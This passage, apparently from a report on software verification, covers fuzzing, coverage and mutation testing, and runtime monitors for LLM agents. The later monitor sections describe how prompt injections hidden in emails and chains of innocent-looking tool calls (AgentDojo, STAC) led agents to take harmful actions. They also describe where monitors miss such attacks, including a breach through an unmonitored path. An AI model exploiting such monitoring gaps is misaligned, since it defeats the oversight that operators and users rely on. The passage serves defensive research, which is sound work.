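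Spring and Böhme also estimate different things. Spring wants to know how many vulnerabilities exist, whereas *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that this fuzzer's next input will reveal something new. A program could have a tiny residual risk in Böhme's sense and still contain thousands of vulnerabilities that this fuzzer would almost never reach. A verifier would be seriously mistaken to read a residual risk of one in a hundred million as the chance that the program is vulnerable.

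Baez and colleagues had similar difficulty predicting how large a timing leak would become. After 3,226 inputs to the Apache function, one of their models predicted a maximum difference of between 47.7 and 98.9 instructions over the next 20,000 inputs. The actual maximum was 96, within that range. But over the next 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs, the actual maximum was above the predicted range each time. Another model followed the data more closely, but a tester who wants to stop early may not know which model to choose.

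### A million fuzzing sessions

OSS-Fuzz fuzzes projects for years, typically in a short daily session that lasts about ten minutes by default. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects and calculated how often each successive session found a bug.

| Session | Share of projects where it found a bug |
|---|---|
| First | 36% |
| Second | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

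Many programs evidently contained bugs that a few minutes of fuzzing could find, so a verifier gains a lot by asking for at least some fuzzing. The last row shows the risk of stopping after a short run without finds. If each daily session had a 2.19% chance of finding a bug, a project would go 30 days without a find about half the time, but would still average about eight sessions a year that found one. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take around 135 sessions in a row without a find.

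The 2.19% comes from projects that kept changing, so it doesn't measure the remaining risk in a finished program. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zhu and others in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing. Shirai and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. The share of code the fuzzer reached had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28% of them. It had stayed the same in 61% of the sessions that found nothing. They attribute the falls to large additions of code that the fuzzer did not yet exercise. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the code grew steadily while the number of lines the fuzzer reached stayed almost constant, so a session there that found no bugs would provide very little evidence about the new code.

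The projects are also unusual in that all had at least 365 coverage measurements and most are important open-source programs whose developers take security seriously. Software from an unknown producer could easily do worse in its first fuzzing sessions.

A fuzzer that has stopped reaching new code may have covered everything it can, or it may be stuck. To tell the difference, a tester would need to know how much code is reachable. Statisticians have proposed estimating this with the species formulas. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to check twelve such estimators. They plan to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, with some deliberately unreachable code, so that they know how much is reachable. They will then check whether that amount falls within each estimator's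 90% confidence interval. For 32 real programs, where nobody knows how much code is reachable, they will group the fuzzer's inputs into longer or shorter periods, which should not affect a reliable estimate.

The paper is a plan published before the experiment, so it has no results. Liyanage and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that gives some reason to doubt the estimators. In it, Kuznetsov and others used similar estimators to predict how many mutants a set of tests could ever detect, and the estimates changed with the way they grouped the tests. Liyanage and colleagues also intend to check a simpler rule from earlier work later, which is to stop when the number of things seen exactly twice reaches the number seen exactly once. In the example with 4,000 paths, 25 had occurred twice and 50 once, so by this rule the fuzzer should continue.

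### When to stop

A verifier who needs a failure rate for ordinary use should fix the number of tests before starting. That number is 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, so a limit of one failure in 10,000 requests calls for 30,000 requests. The verifier draws these at random from a record of real use and tests each with an oracle that judges the answer as well as detecting crashes. If all of them pass, the verifier stops and accepts the claim. If any fails, the producer can repair the program, but the count goes back to zero and the next test needs fresh inputs.

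The verifier must also know about every attempt. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. If a producer runs all 100 tests three times, with new random inputs each time, there is about a 75% chance that at least one run has no failures, and the producer can send only that log.

For a search for crashes and memory errors, no fixed number of inputs is enough. Schloegel and colleagues repeat a common recommendation of 24 hours, but its purpose is to make comparisons between fuzzers fair. It is a reasonable minimum here. A verifier can stop fuzzing a particular version of a program when all of these hold:

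- Several separate runs of at least 24 hours on each driver, with sanitizers on, have found no failures in this version.
- In each run, at least as many behaviours have occurred exactly twice as exactly once.
- Someone has looked at the code the fuzzer never reached and tried new seeds or a new driver. Shirai and colleagues cite an analysis by Gao and others in which the driver's design caused 61.7% of the obstacles that stopped fuzzers from making progress.

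Fuzzing should start again whenever the code changes. If the program must fail less than once in ten million hours, the verifier would do better to prove the critical part correct, or to change the larger system so that one failure of the program cannot cause a disaster. The verifier should not wait for more fuzzing to show such a low failure rate.

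## Measuring coverage and what the measures predict

A fuzzer uses coverage to choose its next input, but a verifier more often sees it as a percentage in a test report, where "92% coverage" means that the tests exercised 92% of the program's elements of one kind. The kind matters because the same tests can score 100% on one measure and close to zero on another.

### Statements, branches, paths and conditions

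Four measures are in common use:

- *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that the tests run at least once.
- *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that occur. An "if" has two outcomes, so full branch coverage needs one test in which the condition is true and one in which it is false, even if the program does nothing special in the false case.
- *Path coverage* is the share of complete routes through the program. Ten "if" statements in a row have 20 outcomes, and two tests can produce them all, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. A loop with no fixed limit has infinitely many, so full path coverage is usually out of reach.
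- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) looks at the separate conditions inside a decision. For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. The aviation standard DO-178B requires it for the most critical software.

The decision "A and (B or C)" has three conditions, so there are eight combinations of true and false. Four of them are enough for full MC/DC:

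| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | false | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 3 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

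MC/DC catches some faults that branch coverage misses. Suppose a programmer types "A and (B and C)" instead of "A and (B or C)". A test with all three conditions true and another with all three false give full branch coverage, and both pass. MC/DC also requires a test in which only B is false. That test fails because the program returns false when the correct result is true.

The four tests in the table can still miss a fault. If the programmer wrote "A and exactly one of B and C", the program would pass all four tests and go wrong only when all three conditions are true. The tests would also achieve full MC/DC on this faulty version.

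### Full coverage with a fault left in

Full coverage can also miss a fault in simpler code. For example, a function might compute the midpoint of two integers as (*a* + *b*)/2 in 32-bit arithmetic. It has one statement and no decisions, so a single test, that the midpoint of 2 and 4 is 3, gives full coverage on every measure above. But the largest signed number that fits in 32 bits is 2,147,483,647. If *a* and *b* are both 1,500,000,000, their sum is too large. In Java it wraps round to −1,294,967,296, and the function returns −647,483,648.

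That test ran the faulty statement with numbers too small to make it fail. A test can also trigger a failure without detecting it. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a class that stores a number, initially 0. One method adds to the number and another reports whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This test runs every statement, but it would still pass if the adding method were empty, because 0 is also even.

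*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) lists four conditions for a test to expose a fault. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into a wrong state, that state must affect the output, and the test must check the part of the output that is wrong. Coverage measures only the first condition. The test of the midpoint function never produces a wrong state. The test of the empty adding method does (0 instead of 6), but the output stays the same. The earlier bank-transfer test can miss a fault at the last step because it checked only the receiving account.

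### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which Canedo used on the air traffic simulator, checks all of these steps at once. It works as follows:

1. Run the tests on the original program. They must all pass.
2. Let a tool make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as "+" to "−", "<" to "≤", or a deleted statement. These copies are the mutants. Discard any that don't compile.
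3. Run the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the mutant. Otherwise it has survived.
4. Divide the number of detected mutants by the number that a test could have detected. The result is the mutation score.

The lecture notes *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If *a* < *b* it returns *a*, and otherwise it returns *b*. The table shows three mutants from the notes and one more, in which the condition is always true.

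| Change | Result for (1, 2) | Result for (2, 1) | Which test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | |
| "<" becomes ">" | 2 | 2 | Either |
| "Return *a*" deleted | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) only |
| Condition always true | 1 | 2 | (2, 1) only |
| "<" becomes "≤" | 1 | 1 | Neither |

A tester who started with only (1, 2) would see that the always-true mutant survived, and could add (2, 1) to detect it. Surviving mutants are useful mainly because each one shows a specific change that the tests fail to detect.

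No test can detect the last mutant, because it differs from the original only in which number it returns when the two are equal. This is an *equivalent mutant* and should not count in the score, so the score with both tests is 3 out of 3, not 3 out of 4. Recognising equivalent mutants is an undecidable problem, so no program can find them all. Somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants or accept a score that is somewhat too low. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* concludes that detecting every mutant is neither practical nor desirable.

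The method is also slow, since it may run the tests once for each mutant. Niedermayr and colleagues used a faster version that deletes the whole body of a method and makes at most two mutants per method. They applied it to 14 Java projects and concluded that coverage is a valid sign of effectiveness for unit tests but not for system tests, which run large parts of a program and check only the end result. But these mutants are easy to detect. For one Java file in a later study, the tests detected 86% of the emptied methods but only 50% of ordinary mutants in the code they ran.

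A verifier should also ask what counted as detecting a mutant. Bartocci and colleagues tested a controller for an automatic gearbox against the property that engine speed and vehicle speed stay below certain limits. In several tests, a mutant's speeds differed from the original's but stayed within the limits. Ordinary mutation testing counted those mutants as detected because the outputs differed, but a test that checked only the property would have passed.

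### Two assumptions behind the score

Mutants are tiny faults, but real faults are often larger. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons to think mutants are informative anyway. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write code that differs from a correct program mostly by small errors. The *coupling effect* is that tests which detect all the simple faults in a program also detect a high percentage of the complex ones.

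The first assumption fails for adversarial producers, who may store the expected answers in a lookup table instead of writing nearly correct code. The second can fail even when the producer is honest. The midpoint function is one small edit away from a correct version, and its single test does very well under mutation testing. If "+" or "/" is replaced with any other arithmetic operator, or the divisor becomes 1 or 3, the function no longer returns 3 for 2 and 4. The test detects all these mutants because none requires large inputs to expose it, but it misses the overflow, which does.

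### Measuring whether the tests check anything

*Checked coverage* is meant to capture some of what mutation testing measures, without creating mutants. It counts a statement only if the tests run it and its result affects a value that some assertion checks. A test with no assertions therefore scores zero, however much code it runs.

That is an improvement, but an assertion can be connected to a statement and still be a poor check. In the even-number example, the adding method affects the value that the test checks, so it counts as checked, even though the test passes without the method. In *Mind the Gap*, Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) point out that checked coverage also fails to detect assertions that can never be false, such as one that a list's length is at least zero.

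Vacuity detection targets a different defect, unreachable assertions. The proof tool's own coverage check had missed the one in the AWS unit proofs, possibly for years. Priya and colleagues call code coverage of a unit proof "at best, a sanity check", since some lines stay uncovered for legitimate reasons and there is no obvious threshold for failing a coverage report. Vacuity detection gives a clearer result for each assertion, but a compiler may delete an unreachable assertion as dead code before the detector can check it. Priya and colleagues reported such deletions, but most were unrelated to the specification, and the reports were too noisy to act on.

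An assertion that is reachable but always true passes a vacuity check. Mutation testing can expose it, because the assertion will not fail on any mutant.

Jain and colleagues define the *oracle gap* as coverage minus mutation score. A large positive gap means that the tests run code without checking it well. In the code that validates Bitcoin transactions, the tests covered 98.7% of statements and detected 75.85% of mutants. In comparable code for Algorand, another cryptocurrency, coverage was 90% and the mutation score was 99.7%. Someone who looked only at coverage would have thought Bitcoin's code was better tested.

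They then examined 26 files from popular Java projects in which coverage was above 80% and the mutation score below 20%. In at least 12, the tests clearly lacked several assertions, and in another 7 the tests lacked one particular kind of assertion. The remaining 7 were false alarms, caused for example by mutants that only altered log messages.

Fuzzing produces the widest gaps between coverage and mutant detection. Bitcoin's fuzz tests covered about as much of the transaction code as its ordinary tests but detected just under 12% of the mutants, as one would expect of tests that mainly check for crashes. They still detected two mutants that the ordinary tests missed, and fuzzing has found subtle real bugs in Bitcoin that hand-written tests would almost never catch.

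### Suite size and the studies that disagree

Researchers have often checked whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults. Across the files in 45 Java projects, Jain and colleagues found a linear correlation of 0.76 between coverage and mutation score. Much of this correlation arises simply because a test cannot detect a change in a line it never runs. When the researchers counted only the lines that the tests ran, the correlation fell to 0.15.

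The number of tests in a suite can create a correlation between its coverage and its effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew random suites of various sizes from the tests of large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and the mutants it detected. According to the results quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's 2021 review, the correlation was moderate to high when suites of all sizes were combined, but typically low to moderate among suites of the same size.

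Suppose that suites of 10 tests cover about 40% of a program and detect about 30% of the mutants, while suites of 100 tests cover about 80% and detect about 70%. Across all the suites, coverage predicts detection well, but it may only be separating small suites from large ones, which we could do by counting the tests. It may not help at all in choosing between two suites of 100 tests.

Raising coverage may still be worthwhile, because a tester usually raises it by adding tests, and comparing suites of equal size excludes the benefit of those extra tests. Suites of equal size also tend to have similar coverage, which makes a correlation harder to detect. And a verifier rarely has to choose between several suites for the same program. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) instead compared suites from many different projects, and found that statement coverage predicted the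 detection of mutants better than block, branch or path coverage.

All of these results use mutants in place of real faults. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resemble real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seem to be harder to detect than real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) made a larger comparison. According to Just's summary for a 2024 keynote, it used 357 real faults from five open-source applications totaling 321,000 lines of code. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, independently of coverage.

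In 2018 Papadakis and others also compared mutation scores with the detection of real faults, but they controlled for the number of tests, and most of the correlation disappeared.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Just and colleagues controlled for coverage, while Papadakis and colleagues controlled for suite size. A large suite will usually detect more mutants and more real faults than a small one. Mutants can therefore resemble real faults fairly well even if the mutation score predicts little beyond what suite size already does. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) avoid correlations across suites by estimating the probability that a suite satisfying a criterion will detect a given fault, which is closer to what a verifier wants to know.

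### Test suites written by AI models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated earlier work by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Papadakis and colleagues, using tests written by language models. They took faulty and repaired versions of 318 methods from 17 Java projects and asked 11 models to write tests for both versions. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 configurations. Together these produced 101,123 tests. A suite detected a fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one.

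When the models saw the repaired code, coverage and mutation score predicted well which model's tests would detect more faults. The table gives the correlations across the 13 configurations, first for suites of whatever size the model produced, then for suites of ten tests.

| Measure, averaged over methods | Correlation with faults detected, any size | Ten tests per suite |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.59 |
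| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Within a single model, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was typically below 0.2, so a difference in coverage between two collections of suites from the same model is very weak evidence about which detects more faults. Higher average branch coverage is a reason to prefer one model over another, but that comparison rests on only 13 data points, some from the same model in two modes, so the exact values are uncertain.

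Suite size mattered much less here than in the earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the suites were built differently. The earlier researchers drew tests at random from a whole project, so each additional test was likely to reach something new. A model writing tests for one method tends to write more when the method needs more, so a larger suite isn't necessarily more thorough.

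When the models were given the faulty code, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was weak in every comparison. One of the methods was supposed to compare two pieces of text, but returned "false" when they had the same content but were stored as different types. One model wrote a test that expected "true" when given the repaired code, and a test that expected "false" when given the faulty code. Both tests ran the relevant code, but the second recorded the fault as correct behaviour, as EvoSuite's tests did for the planted faults described earlier.

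Mutation testing cannot help in this situation. It requires every test to pass on the original program, so any test that exposes an existing fault has to be removed before measurement starts.

If a verifier has accepted a program and wants tests to protect it against later changes, they can reasonably assume that the present version is correct and use coverage to compare the models that write the tests. They can't assume this while still deciding whether to accept the program, and if a model wrote the tests by reading the program, their coverage is poor evidence that they would have revealed a fault already in it.

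Coverage also can't separate strong test suites from weak ones once nearly all of them reach the maximum. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 classes to ten model configurations with four prompts, which produced 4,000 suites. Mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage (0.11) and branch coverage (0.10). But coverage hardly varied. The median was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, and three of the four prompts had asked for high or full coverage. The low correlations therefore aren't good evidence that coverage is uninformative in general.

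These results also leave out test suites that did not run to completion. Between 16.5% and 77.8% of suites completed, depending on the configuration. The two DeepSeek configurations had among the highest mutation scores, about 94% on average, but more than four in five of their suites failed to complete. A verifier who receives a mutation score should therefore ask how many suites it excludes.

### Using coverage to find what was not tested

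Coverage is most informative about the code that the tests did not run. Tests cannot detect a fault in a line they never run, whoever wrote them and however good their assertions are. The verifier should therefore ask for a list of the missed lines and branches as well as the coverage percentage. For each item, the producer can add a test, delete the code if nothing uses it, or explain why it is hard to test, as with code that handles a disk failure.

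This list cannot include code that should exist but doesn't. If the specification says that a bank must reject negative transfers and the program has no such check, the tests can cover every line without trying a negative amount. Only comparing the tests with the specification will reveal the gap.

For code that the tests already run, checking the tests against a sample of mutants is more useful than raising coverage. Jain and colleagues used at most 100 mutants per file. Files with high coverage and many surviving mutants are the best place to start, because somebody thought them important enough to test but may have forgotten the assertions.

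A minimum coverage figure is a poor condition for acceptance. A 2015 blog post with the same title as Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper quotes their advice against using coverage as a quality target, though they considered it useful for finding under-tested code. A producer can reach a coverage target with tests that check very little, even without intending to mislead. In a Java database library that Jain and colleagues examined, one new test raised a file's coverage from 88.6% to 99.6%, but its mutation score only from 41.1% to 47.9%, because the test tried only the case in which nothing goes wrong. Under a 95% coverage requirement, the file would have failed before that test and passed afterwards, with more than half of its mutants still undetected.

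## Checking the program while it runs

Developers run test suites, fuzzers and coverage tools before anyone relies on the program. A runtime check, whether built into the program or monitoring it from outside, also covers the inputs the program receives in use, including those no tester thought of.

### Assertions and contracts

An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if a given condition is false. For example, the last line of a sort function could assert that the output is in order.

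A *contract* puts such checks at the boundary of a function. It tests the precondition when the function starts and the postcondition when it returns, so a failure shows where to look for the fault. If the precondition fails, the caller supplied a bad input, but if it holds and the postcondition fails, the function is wrong.

Some checks take more computation than the work they protect. Binary search finds a number in an ordered list of a million elements in about 20 comparisons, but checking its precondition, that the list is in order, takes 999,999. Programmers therefore often switch assertions off in the released program, and Java ignores them by default. A verifier relying on assertions should check that they are active in the version that will run.

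An assertion checks the program's values at one moment. Many rules concern the order of events, such as "never pay a refund before a manager approves it", and checking them requires a record of earlier events. A separate runtime monitor usually does this by reading a stream of events, such as files opened or messages sent, an approach called *runtime verification*. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, points out that proof methods typically assume a complete and accurate model of the system. A monitor needs only the events, so it can check a component whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

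### Turning a rule into a monitor

Take the rule "no file is deleted without prior approval of that file". *Past-time temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators such as **once**, which means "now or at some earlier moment". In this logic the rule is

$$\mathbf{always}\ \forall f\ \big(\mathrm{delete}(f) \Rightarrow \mathbf{once}\ \mathrm{approve}(f)\big)$$

In words, whenever the program deletes a file *f*, somebody must already have approved the deletion of *f*.

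The monitor doesn't have to store the whole history to check this. It keeps only the set *A* of approved files and updates it after each event:

$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cup \{f : \text{event } i \text{ approves } f\}$$

When a deletion arrives, the monitor looks the file up in the set. Its memory grows with the number of approved files, however many other events go by. Here it is on a run of five events:

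| Event | Approved files | Verdict on this event | Verdict on the run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve report.txt | report.txt | Allowed | No violation |
| 2. Delete report.txt | report.txt | Allowed | No violation |
| 3. Delete notes.txt | report.txt | Violation | Violated |
| 4. Approve notes.txt | report.txt, notes.txt | Allowed | Violated |
| 5. Delete notes.txt | report.txt, notes.txt | Allowed | Violated |

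Event 5 makes sense only if the monitor blocked event 3, since otherwise notes.txt would already be gone. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes an attempt from a completed effect for this reason. An auditor needs the last column, because the program did attempt a forbidden deletion. A gate that decides which deletions to allow needs the second-to-last column. If it used the last column, it would refuse every deletion after event 3, even approved ones. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would not solve this, because the reset would erase approvals that are still valid.

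Writing the rule formally also exposes a gap in the English version. Approvals never expire, so if someone creates a new report.txt next year, the program may delete it based on the approval in event 1. A time limit, such as requiring an approval within the last six events, would narrow this gap.

Limits counted in events can go wrong without warning. Ferrando notes that if the monitor's input leaves out some events, an old approval looks more recent than it is. An approval can also look older than it is when one action makes several facts true at once. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a monitor which receives those facts one at a time will treat them as successive moments, and its time windows will drift.

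### What a finite run can settle

Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness in 1985. A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. The deletion rule is a safety property, because approving notes.txt at event 4 doesn't undo the attempt at event 3. ("Safety" is a technical term here, and a program can satisfy a safety property while doing a great deal of harm.)

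A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite run could still go on to satisfy it. For example, if every request must eventually get an answer, a request that has waited a year does not show that the program has broken the rule, because the answer may come tomorrow.

Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. If every request must get an answer within 24 hours, then a run violates the property once 24 hours pass without an answer, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. The monitor needs a clock as well as a stream of events to detect this, because the violation is the absence of an event.

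Many monitors give one of three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "false" if every possible continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

| Rule | Can a finite run give "false"? | Can a finite run give "true"? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never deletes a file without prior approval | Yes | No |
| The program eventually sends a report | No | Yes |
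| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every request gets an answer within 24 hours | Yes | No |

The third rule is not *monitorable*, because the verdict stays inconclusive forever. A run that doesn't violate the first rule also leaves its verdict inconclusive. So, like a passed test suite, a monitor that has reported no violation shows only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

Many real runs do end, so a monitor can check more rules. ContrAgent, the monitor described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), divides "inconclusive" into two verdicts, according to whether the run would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. Suppose an AI agent must send a confirmation after each refund. Once the agent has paid a refund, the run violates the rule for the moment, but a later confirmation can still fix that. When the session is about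 to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of the missing confirmation. If the agent still doesn't send it, the violation becomes final.

### What a monitor can prevent

Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only observe a program and halt it can enforce safety properties but no others. Its decision to halt can depend only on the events so far. For a liveness property, those events never justify halting, because the run might still satisfy the property later and halting would prevent that. The monitor also can't enforce rules that compare several runs, because it observes only one. For example, the timing leak in the Apache security library appears only when someone compares runs with different secrets.

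Even some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor that can only halt the program. If a program must answer within 24 hours, halting it just before the deadline doesn't produce the answer. The monitor would have to act, perhaps by sending a standard reply. ContrAgent has some ability to act, since it can redirect a call to a safer alternative or refer it to a person.

Ferrando sets out conditions under which blocking actions is enough to prevent every forbidden effect:

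- Every effect passes through the monitor. (In the July 2026 breach at OpenAI, the agents used a path that it did not cover.)
- The monitor deals with one action at a time, so it knows exactly which effects have already happened.
- It rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejected action really does not take place, and neither does any action that the monitor fails to judge because it has crashed or run out of time.

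A short induction proves that the monitored program never breaks the rule. The rule holds before the program does anything. The monitor releases an action only if the rule will still hold afterward, and blocked actions have no effect.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend €100 and requests two payments of €60 at the same moment. A monitor that checks both requests before either payment goes through will approve both.

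The last condition makes the monitor *fail closed*, so a broken monitor stops the work. Stopping is usually acceptable when the program is deleting files. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers need another safe response, such as handing control to a simpler program. A monitor that *fails open* lets the work continue, but without protection while the monitor is broken.

The timing of the check also matters. Kekatos and colleagues place their monitor between the agent and its tools and try each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world, so a refused action never changes the real state. A monitor that checks only an action's result may be too late because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, withholding a tool's result from an agent doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

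Even a monitor that reliably blocks violations doesn't let a verifier predict how often the program will break the rule. A program that the monitor has to stop on every second request may be harmless, but nobody would want to use it.

### What 100% conformance means

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that can, for example, read email or transfer money. Nobody can yet verify the model's reasoning, but that reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, so those calls are a natural place to put a monitor.

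*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor of this kind called Agent-C. One of its rules allows the agent to look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run and uses an automatic solver to check whether the run could still satisfy every rule. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

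Kamath and colleagues report 100% conformance to rules that they translated from τ-bench's written customer-service policies into Agent-C's rule language. τ-bench is a benchmark in which a second AI model plays the customer. The researchers ran 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The last column counts only tasks that the agent completed while following the rules.

| Tasks and model | Agent-C | Conformance | Tasks completed within the rules |
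|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| | On | 100% | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | Off | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| | On | 100% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| | On | 100% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Off | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| | On | 100% | 42.8% |

The design should produce this 100%, because Kamath and colleagues prove that a run that has followed the rules so far still follows them after any call Agent-C releases. The experiment is good evidence that the implementation works, but it can't show that the rules are the right ones or that the translation captured the policy. An agent that never called a tool would also break none of the rules about what must come before a call. With Agent-C on, both models still failed more than half of the airline tasks.

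The gain in completed tasks is modest but encouraging, because a strict monitor might be expected to reduce completions. Presumably some agents that would have broken a rule found a permitted way to finish after Agent-C blocked their first call. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task to 480 seconds, from 333 without any monitor.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of cases on the retail half. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task. For attacks that would break one of the encoded rules, the proof is much better evidence than this result, provided that nothing else alters the tools' data in the meantime. For other attacks, the proof doesn't apply and the 34 cases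 are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 8%.

### Following the rules and avoiding harm

Agents can break rules without doing any obvious harm. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check 4,464 recorded customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the type of service, but in each of those tasks it broke a rule at least once. Much of this comes from a single rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude's successful conversations broke that rule. A company may have good reasons for it, but breaking it is much less serious than issuing a fraudulent refund.

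Agents can also do harm without breaking any rule. The benchmark AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, such as emails, to test whether the agent obeys them. Xiao and colleagues replayed the benchmark's recorded runs for 22 models and estimate that ContrAgent would cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker might only want it to say something in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but the values in the call were legitimate in themselves, so it broke no rule.

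ContrAgent would have wrongly stopped only 0.8% of legitimate work in that test, but this figure is probably too low because its rules used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which recipients were legitimate for each task. A company using an agent on new tasks would not have those solutions.

Monitoring looks best when the rules are complete. In SOPBench, every task comes with a precise operating procedure, and the agent should complete the tasks that the procedure permits and refuse the rest. Without the procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but correctly refused only 32% of the forbidden ones. Putting the procedure in the prompt raised correct refusals to 94%, but completed tasks fell to 64%. ContrAgent achieved 98% and 90%. This is a clear improvement over prompting, but SOPBench defines safety as following the procedure, so an agent that conforms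 is safe by definition.

### What the log has to record

A monitor can apply a rule correctly only if the events contain the information that the rule needs. Ferrando makes this precise. Let obs(*h*) be what the monitor sees of a history *h*. A monitor can give the right verdict on every history if and only if, for all histories *h* and *h*′,

$$\mathrm{obs}(h) = \mathrm{obs}(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{verdict}(h) = \mathrm{verdict}(h')$$

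Suppose the log records approvals and deletions but not file names. Approving report.txt and then deleting it produces the same log as approving report.txt and then deleting notes.txt. The first is allowed and the second is not, so no monitor that reads only this log can classify both correctly.

Missing information can cause both false passes and false alarms. Ferrando tested an agent that had to get approval for each incident before sending a report about it. With full information, the monitors correctly judged all eight requests, six unsafe and two safe. Without the incident numbers, they let one unsafe report through, because an approval for one incident seemed to cover another. When they received no events from the component that recorded approvals, they blocked both safe reports. Ferrando constructed these cases by hand, so they show how the errors arise but not how common they are.

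To see what existing logs contain, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each lead to a harmful act through a chain of innocent-looking tool calls. Their five rules required earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protection, making payments, sending data out and operating devices.

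| Recorded runs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks with no attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |

A monitor that stopped three in ten ordinary tasks would be unusable for blocking actions automatically, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend these rules only for choosing runs that a person should review. They attribute the false alarms to the logs. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the monitor in effect flagged every payment, deletion or similar action, which a simple keyword search could have done. On banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the ordinary runs.

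Better logging alone would not solve this, because the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and can never approve anything. In τ-bench, where the user can reply, 52.5% of runs contain clear permission before the agent changes any data.

The monitor also missed attacks that no rule covered. Most of the 136 STAC attacks it failed to flag ended in an action outside the five kinds, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry.

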